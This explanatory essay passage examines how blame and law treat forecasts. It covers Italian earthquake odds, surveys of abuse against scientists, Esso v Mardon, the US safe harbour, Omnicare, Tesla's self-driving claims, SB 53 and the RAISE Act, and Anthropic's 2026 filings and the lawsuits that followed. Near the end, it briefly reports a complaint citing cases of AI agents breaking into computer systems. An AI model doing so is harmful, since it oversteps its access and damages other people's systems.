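Italy also improved its forecasts. After the disaster, the government appointed an international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan. In 2011 the commission recommended that authorities regularly publish the short-term odds of earthquakes. It noted that even when these odds rise many times over, the chance of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% a day. Italy's geophysics institute went on to build a system that calculates weekly probabilities, but as in Britain, it was set up to send them to planners, in this case the Civil Protection Department, and not to the public. Fear of prosecution may be part of the reason. Another reason is that officials had no agreed advice for a town where the risk had risen a hundredfold but was still under 1%.

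### Threats against scientists

Scientists who speak in public can also face abuse from strangers. In October 2021 *Nature* published a survey by the journalist Bianca Nogrady of 321 scientists who had given media interviews about Covid-19. Fifteen per cent had received death threats, and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Those who reported the most frequent attacks were the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media.

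*Nature* found many of its respondents through science media centres, which put journalists in touch with researchers, and did not present them as a random sample. Scientists who had been abused had more reason to respond, which would push the figures up. But those whom threats had already driven out of public life were less likely to be on a media centre's list, so the survey could also have missed them.

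In 2022, the journal *Science* surveyed a wider group, inviting more than 9,000 researchers who had published on Covid-19. Only 510 answered, and 38% of them reported some kind of attack. If nobody who ignored the invitation had been attacked, the share among everyone invited would be about 2%. The true share was surely higher, but too few researchers replied to show by how much.

Climate scientists report similar treatment. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 of them, and 39% said they had experienced online abuse because of their work. The share was 73% among those who appeared in the media at least once a month. Scientists who speak publicly more often may draw more abuse, or those who had been abused may have been more likely to answer the survey.

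The surveys are good evidence that many scientists face abuse for speaking publicly, but weaker evidence that the abuse silences them, because they rely on respondents' own accounts of how willing they are to speak. They are even weaker evidence about forecasts, because much of the abuse over Covid-19 concerned vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. A modeller whose forecasts were all accurate could still have received threats.

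### Caution and candour in AI

There are some recorded cases of AI forecasters hedging, and far fewer of them stopping. The AI Futures Project changed its website in response to confusion over the dates in *AI 2027*, so criticism led it to present its forecasts more clearly. It kept publishing revisions, moving its dates both earlier and later. It later made its dates conditional on nobody slowing AI down, but that change is harder to attribute to blame, because the reason it gave was confusion among its own members.

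OpenAI hedged its goal of building an automated research intern, but nothing in the announcement shows that earlier criticism was the reason. The hedging might equally reflect doubt about a hard research problem, or legal advice.

The most direct testimony about the effect of blame comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, and it concerns commitments rather than forecasts. He wrote that he would have argued for a less ambitious safety policy if he had foreseen the anger over loosening it. But he was also defending his employer against that blame, and the company gave other reasons for replacing its commitments with goals.

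Some people have made or defended forecasts despite an obvious reason to stay quiet. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction two months before his employer, Anthropic, first sold shares to the public. When critics called Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code a miss, he defended it.

These cases are weak evidence that criticism has made AI forecasters withhold their forecasts. Such evidence would miss the effect if it existed, because it shows when forecasters revise a published forecast but not when they decide against publishing one. The public learned about the Met Office's unpublished outlook because British law let a journalist request it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would forecast internally what each new model could do, but journalists have no similar right to see those forecasts.

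## How the law separates forecasts from promises

Courts have to decide what a forecaster owes people who relied on a failed forecast. One of the clearest answers comes from an English case about a petrol station.

### A petrol station built back to front

In 1961 the oil company Esso planned a filling station on a busy street in Southport and estimated that it would sell 200,000 gallons a year. The town's planners then made Esso put the pumps behind the showroom, where passing drivers couldn't see them. Esso never revised its estimate, and in 1963 its local managers gave it to Philip Mardon, a prospective tenant. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 gallons more realistic, but one of the managers had forty years' experience in the trade, so Mardon deferred to him and took the lease. He sold about 58,000 gallons in his first year and 87,000 in his third, and lost all the capital he had put in.

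Esso argued that its forecast of 200,000 gallons was only an opinion. The trial judge awarded Mardon some damages for negligence but found no warranty, which is a contractual assurance that a statement is true. He thought a warranty had to amount to "I guarantee that this will happen". The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976). It held that Esso had warranted that it made the forecast with reasonable care and skill, though it had not guaranteed the figure. Esso had broken that warranty by ignoring the new layout.

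Lord Justice Ormrod said Esso would not have broken its warranty if a rival had opened across the street or an unforeseen traffic scheme had diverted the cars, even though Mardon might have sold just as little petrol. If Esso had promised sales of 200,000 gallons, Mardon could have claimed the profits of a station that sold that much. Because Esso had only forecast that figure, Lord Denning, the senior judge, based the damages on what Mardon had lost by taking the lease, including £6,270 of capital and a £7,774 overdraft.

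The expert is responsible for the quality of the forecast, and the listener bears the risk that a careful forecast turns out wrong. This is a middle position between "it was only a forecast" and "they broke their promise". Suppose an AI laboratory tells a chip supplier that it will probably need 10,000 processors in 2027, and the supplier signs a contract on that basis. If a competitor unexpectedly takes the laboratory's customers, the supplier has no claim like Mardon's. But if the laboratory had already cancelled the project that needed the processors and was still quoting the old number, the supplier would have a strong one.

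Mardon's case depended on Esso knowing much more than he did and wanting him to act on its figure. Esso's lawyer cited an older case in which a New Zealand farmer had said that his land would support 2,000 sheep. Nobody had farmed sheep there and the buyer could judge the land as well as the farmer could, so the statement was only an opinion. English courts are also reluctant to let the general public sue over published statements. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on its accounts when buying shares. Someone who changes career after reading *AI 2027* would therefore be very unlikely to have a claim against its authors.

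### The American safe harbour

American investors can sue companies over their published statements. By the 1990s, many companies complained that shareholders sued whenever a projection failed. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which gives companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products.

A company whose shares already trade can use the safe harbour in two main ways. It can label a statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. "Actual results may vary" is too general, but "we may miss this date because our only supplier cannot make enough chips" might be enough. If the company gave no adequate warning, it is still protected unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

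The safe harbour is much more lenient towards forecasters than the rule in Mardon's case. Esso's managers believed their number, so they would have kept this protection despite their carelessness. Several federal appeals courts have gone further and held that a good enough warning protects even a speaker who knew the forecast was false. But courts have also refused to call a warning meaningful when the company warns that something might happen and knows that it already has.

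Congress did not extend the safe harbour to claims about present facts, lawsuits by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors in such a company have no earlier public forecasts to compare with results. Courts can still consider warnings under an older doctrine, which holds that a forecast surrounded by specific cautions may not mislead a reasonable reader.

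### When an opinion misleads

A company going public in the United States has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. People who bought the shares can sue for their losses if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how this rule applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the opinion had been false. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

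But she said an opinion can still break the law if the speaker does not hold it, supports it with a false fact, or misleads by leaving out facts about its basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume that it has seriously looked into the question. The statement may mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. The company need not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

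Suppose an AI company writes in its S-1, "We believe we will have X by 2027." Missing the date would not by itself make the company liable. It could be liable if its own forecasters had put the chance of meeting that date at 5% and it left this out, because investors would have assumed that its internal evidence broadly supported its belief. Under *Omnicare*, as in Mardon's case, liability can depend on how the speaker arrived at the statement. But *Omnicare* does not create a general duty to forecast carefully, so investors have to identify particular facts the company should have disclosed.

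### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic could not use the safe harbour for its share offering in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company's October filing contained 90 pages on risk and raised the possibility of "existential risk to humanity". Such warnings help protect a company from investors who later claim they were not warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless thought the company had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

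Zinner (2026) documented in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company changed its account of its own acceleration twice in just over two weeks. The table's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress with AI's help.

| Filing | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
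| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The first change turned a possible problem into one that had already occurred, a difference American courts take seriously. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that someone *could* misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it. A lawyer who knew that case would probably have advised Anthropic to make the change.

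The announcement of 10 November combines a factual claim, that Anthropic made the determination, with a forecast, because whether the determination was right depends partly on future models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows for forecasts, since the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. If the expected acceleration never comes, the forecast will have been wrong, but under *Omnicare* that alone would not make Anthropic liable.

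Investors would have a better case if Anthropic had left out evidence that conflicted with its stated view. It told them that the determination rested on expectations and that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", which show acceleration only after it has happened. But Zinner points out that the company did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, which had reviewed the internal evidence, said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts about future models, among other things. Nothing public suggests that those forecasts contradict the filing, and *Omnicare* doesn't require a company to publish all its reasons.

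### Tesla's dates and Tesla's hardware

Courts have considered both kinds of statement in lawsuits against the carmaker Tesla. In October 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Tesla had also been telling customers since 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

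In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed a shareholder complaint over Tesla's statements about self-driving, partly because the safe harbour covered statements about the company's plans and expected progress.

Car owners got further in May 2024, when another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let them pursue claims about the hardware and about the cars' supposed ability to drive themselves across the country. They were suing as consumers, so Tesla could not rely on the safe harbour that applies to investors' claims. If a car sold in 2017 lacked the sensors or computer needed for self-driving, the claim about its hardware was false on the day of the sale, and the owner didn't have to wait for a predicted date to pass before suing.

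The hardware claim depended on a forecast, because in 2016 nobody had written the software for full self-driving or could be sure how much computing power it would need. But Tesla presented the claim as a fact about the car. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had paid for the software. An AI company takes a similar risk when it tells a customer "our model can already do this safely." If it says "we expect the next model to do it," the customer can judge the statement as a forecast.

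In 2025 Lin let thousands of California buyers sue together over the hardware claim. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the owners have asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

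Mardon had no difficulty proving reliance, because Esso's managers gave him their figure in person. Proving it is much harder for thousands of people suing together over a sentence on a website, which some of them may never have read, and few will sue alone over a few thousand dollars. A company can therefore face less legal risk from a public statement than from a private one, even though the public statement reaches far more people.

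A regulator can avoid this problem. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing.

### Safety frameworks with legal force

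Courts can also treat a commitment as a goal. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code and then broken it. The court called such codes "inherently aspirational". A judge might take the same view of many voluntary AI safety policies.

California changed this for some AI companies with a law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it protects model weights. A company may change its framework, but must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

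The law therefore makes a company's published framework binding for as long as the company keeps it. If Anthropic had made its 2023 commitment to pause in such a framework, it would have had to honour the commitment or openly replace it, though it could have replaced it with goals. Companies can also decide what to put in the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, so a statement in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically have the same force.

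SB 53 also covers statements outside the framework. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so an honest but careless reassurance could break the law, much as Esso's honest but careless forecast did. An estimate that later proves wrong doesn't break it if the company had good grounds at the time.

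New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, would originally have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later amended it to follow California's text closely, including the duty to publish and follow a framework, the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

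The table compares how these rules treat a forecast that turns out wrong. None of them makes a speaker liable for the miss alone.

| Rule | The speaker was honest but careless | The speaker knew the forecast was false |
|---|---|---|
| Mardon's case | Liable to someone invited to rely on it | Liable |
| Safe harbour of 1995 | Protected | Liable, unless a court finds the warnings sufficient |
| *Omnicare* | Liable if omitted facts about its basis made it misleading | Liable |
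| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In breach if it was misleading and unreasonable | In breach if it was misleading |

Enforcement may be weak. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Vague wording is also a problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write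 ambiguous ones.

### Forecasts as proof of what a company knew

All these rules concern forecasts that turned out wrong, but a forecast can also be used against the company that made it because it came true.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. It tested them with methods like those Hausfather and colleagues had used on public projections. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% were consistent with the warming that followed. Their average skill score was about 0.7, higher than that of any of Hansen's three scenarios on temperature alone. The company's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In the same period, its executives publicly described climate science as too uncertain to justify drastic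 action.

Supran and colleagues argued that a company whose own scientists forecast warming this well could not honestly tell the public that nobody could forecast it. They did not treat the projections as promises. ExxonMobil has long denied hiding what it knew, and its scientists published many of their results in publicly available journals. Those publications weaken the claim of secrecy, but they don't explain why executives expressed so much more doubt than the scientists did.

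Proving what a defendant knew is only part of a legal case. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to show that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The case concerned particular statements to investors, and the judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups used AI companies' forecasts in a similar way when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices.

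Irreplaceable Education Fund and others' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." ExxonMobil's critics compared the company's private forecasts with the doubt it expressed publicly, but the AI forecasts were public from the start.

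The forecasts help show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that developing AI breaks the law. The phrase "really, really badly" could also mean many things short of extinction. The groups also cite recent cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems, which are evidence of harm that has already happened. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no court had ruled on the allegations and no company had responded.

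### Would silence have been safer?

If plaintiffs can use a company's warnings against it, its lawyers may advise it to stop giving them. Whether that advice is good depends on what happens if the company stays silent and its private forecasts come out. Suppose it loses K if plaintiffs can prove that it knew of a danger, and a further X if they can also prove that it hid the danger. A public warning proves knowledge, so it costs K. If the company stays silent, plaintiffs find its internal forecasts with probability d, and silence costs d(K + X) on average. Silence is cheaper when

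d < K / (K + X)

If hiding the danger doubles the loss, so that K and X are both 100, silence costs less on average than disclosure when the chance of discovery, d, is below 50%. If juries and judges punish concealment more harshly and X is 300, silence costs less only when d is below 25%. If they don't punish concealment at all, silence never costs more than disclosure. Laws that protect whistleblowers, such as SB 53, raise d. A lawsuit that survives its early stages also raises d, because American plaintiffs can then demand internal documents.

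A company could reduce its legal risk further by never making the forecast, since plaintiffs would then have no document to find. This would be the worst result for safety, and the safe harbour does little to prevent it, because people who never investigate have no actual knowledge. The rule in Mardon's case partly prevents it by making experts liable for carelessness. SB 53 does so more directly by requiring large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and then to follow that description. But neither state requires them to publish a probability.

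The law on share offerings pushes companies the other way, towards disclosure. On 10 November, Anthropic warned in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. The warning helped to protect Anthropic from claims by its investors. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted it in their complaint to support their attempt to shut down the company's research.

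The warnings and the lawsuit did not visibly hurt the sale. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. Investors might have paid more without the warnings, or they might not have taken them seriously, but the company did not have to hide its view of the risk to raise the money.

Statements in favour of slowing down have also led to a lawsuit. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law normally lets a company slow down by itself but restricts agreements between competitors, so a leader who calls for an industry-wide slowdown takes a legal risk that one who only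 forecasts a catastrophe does not.

Amodei kept speaking publicly while both suits were pending. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model and explained why. But Anthropic has built its reputation on talking about risk, and companies with less to gain from being open may respond to lawsuits differently.
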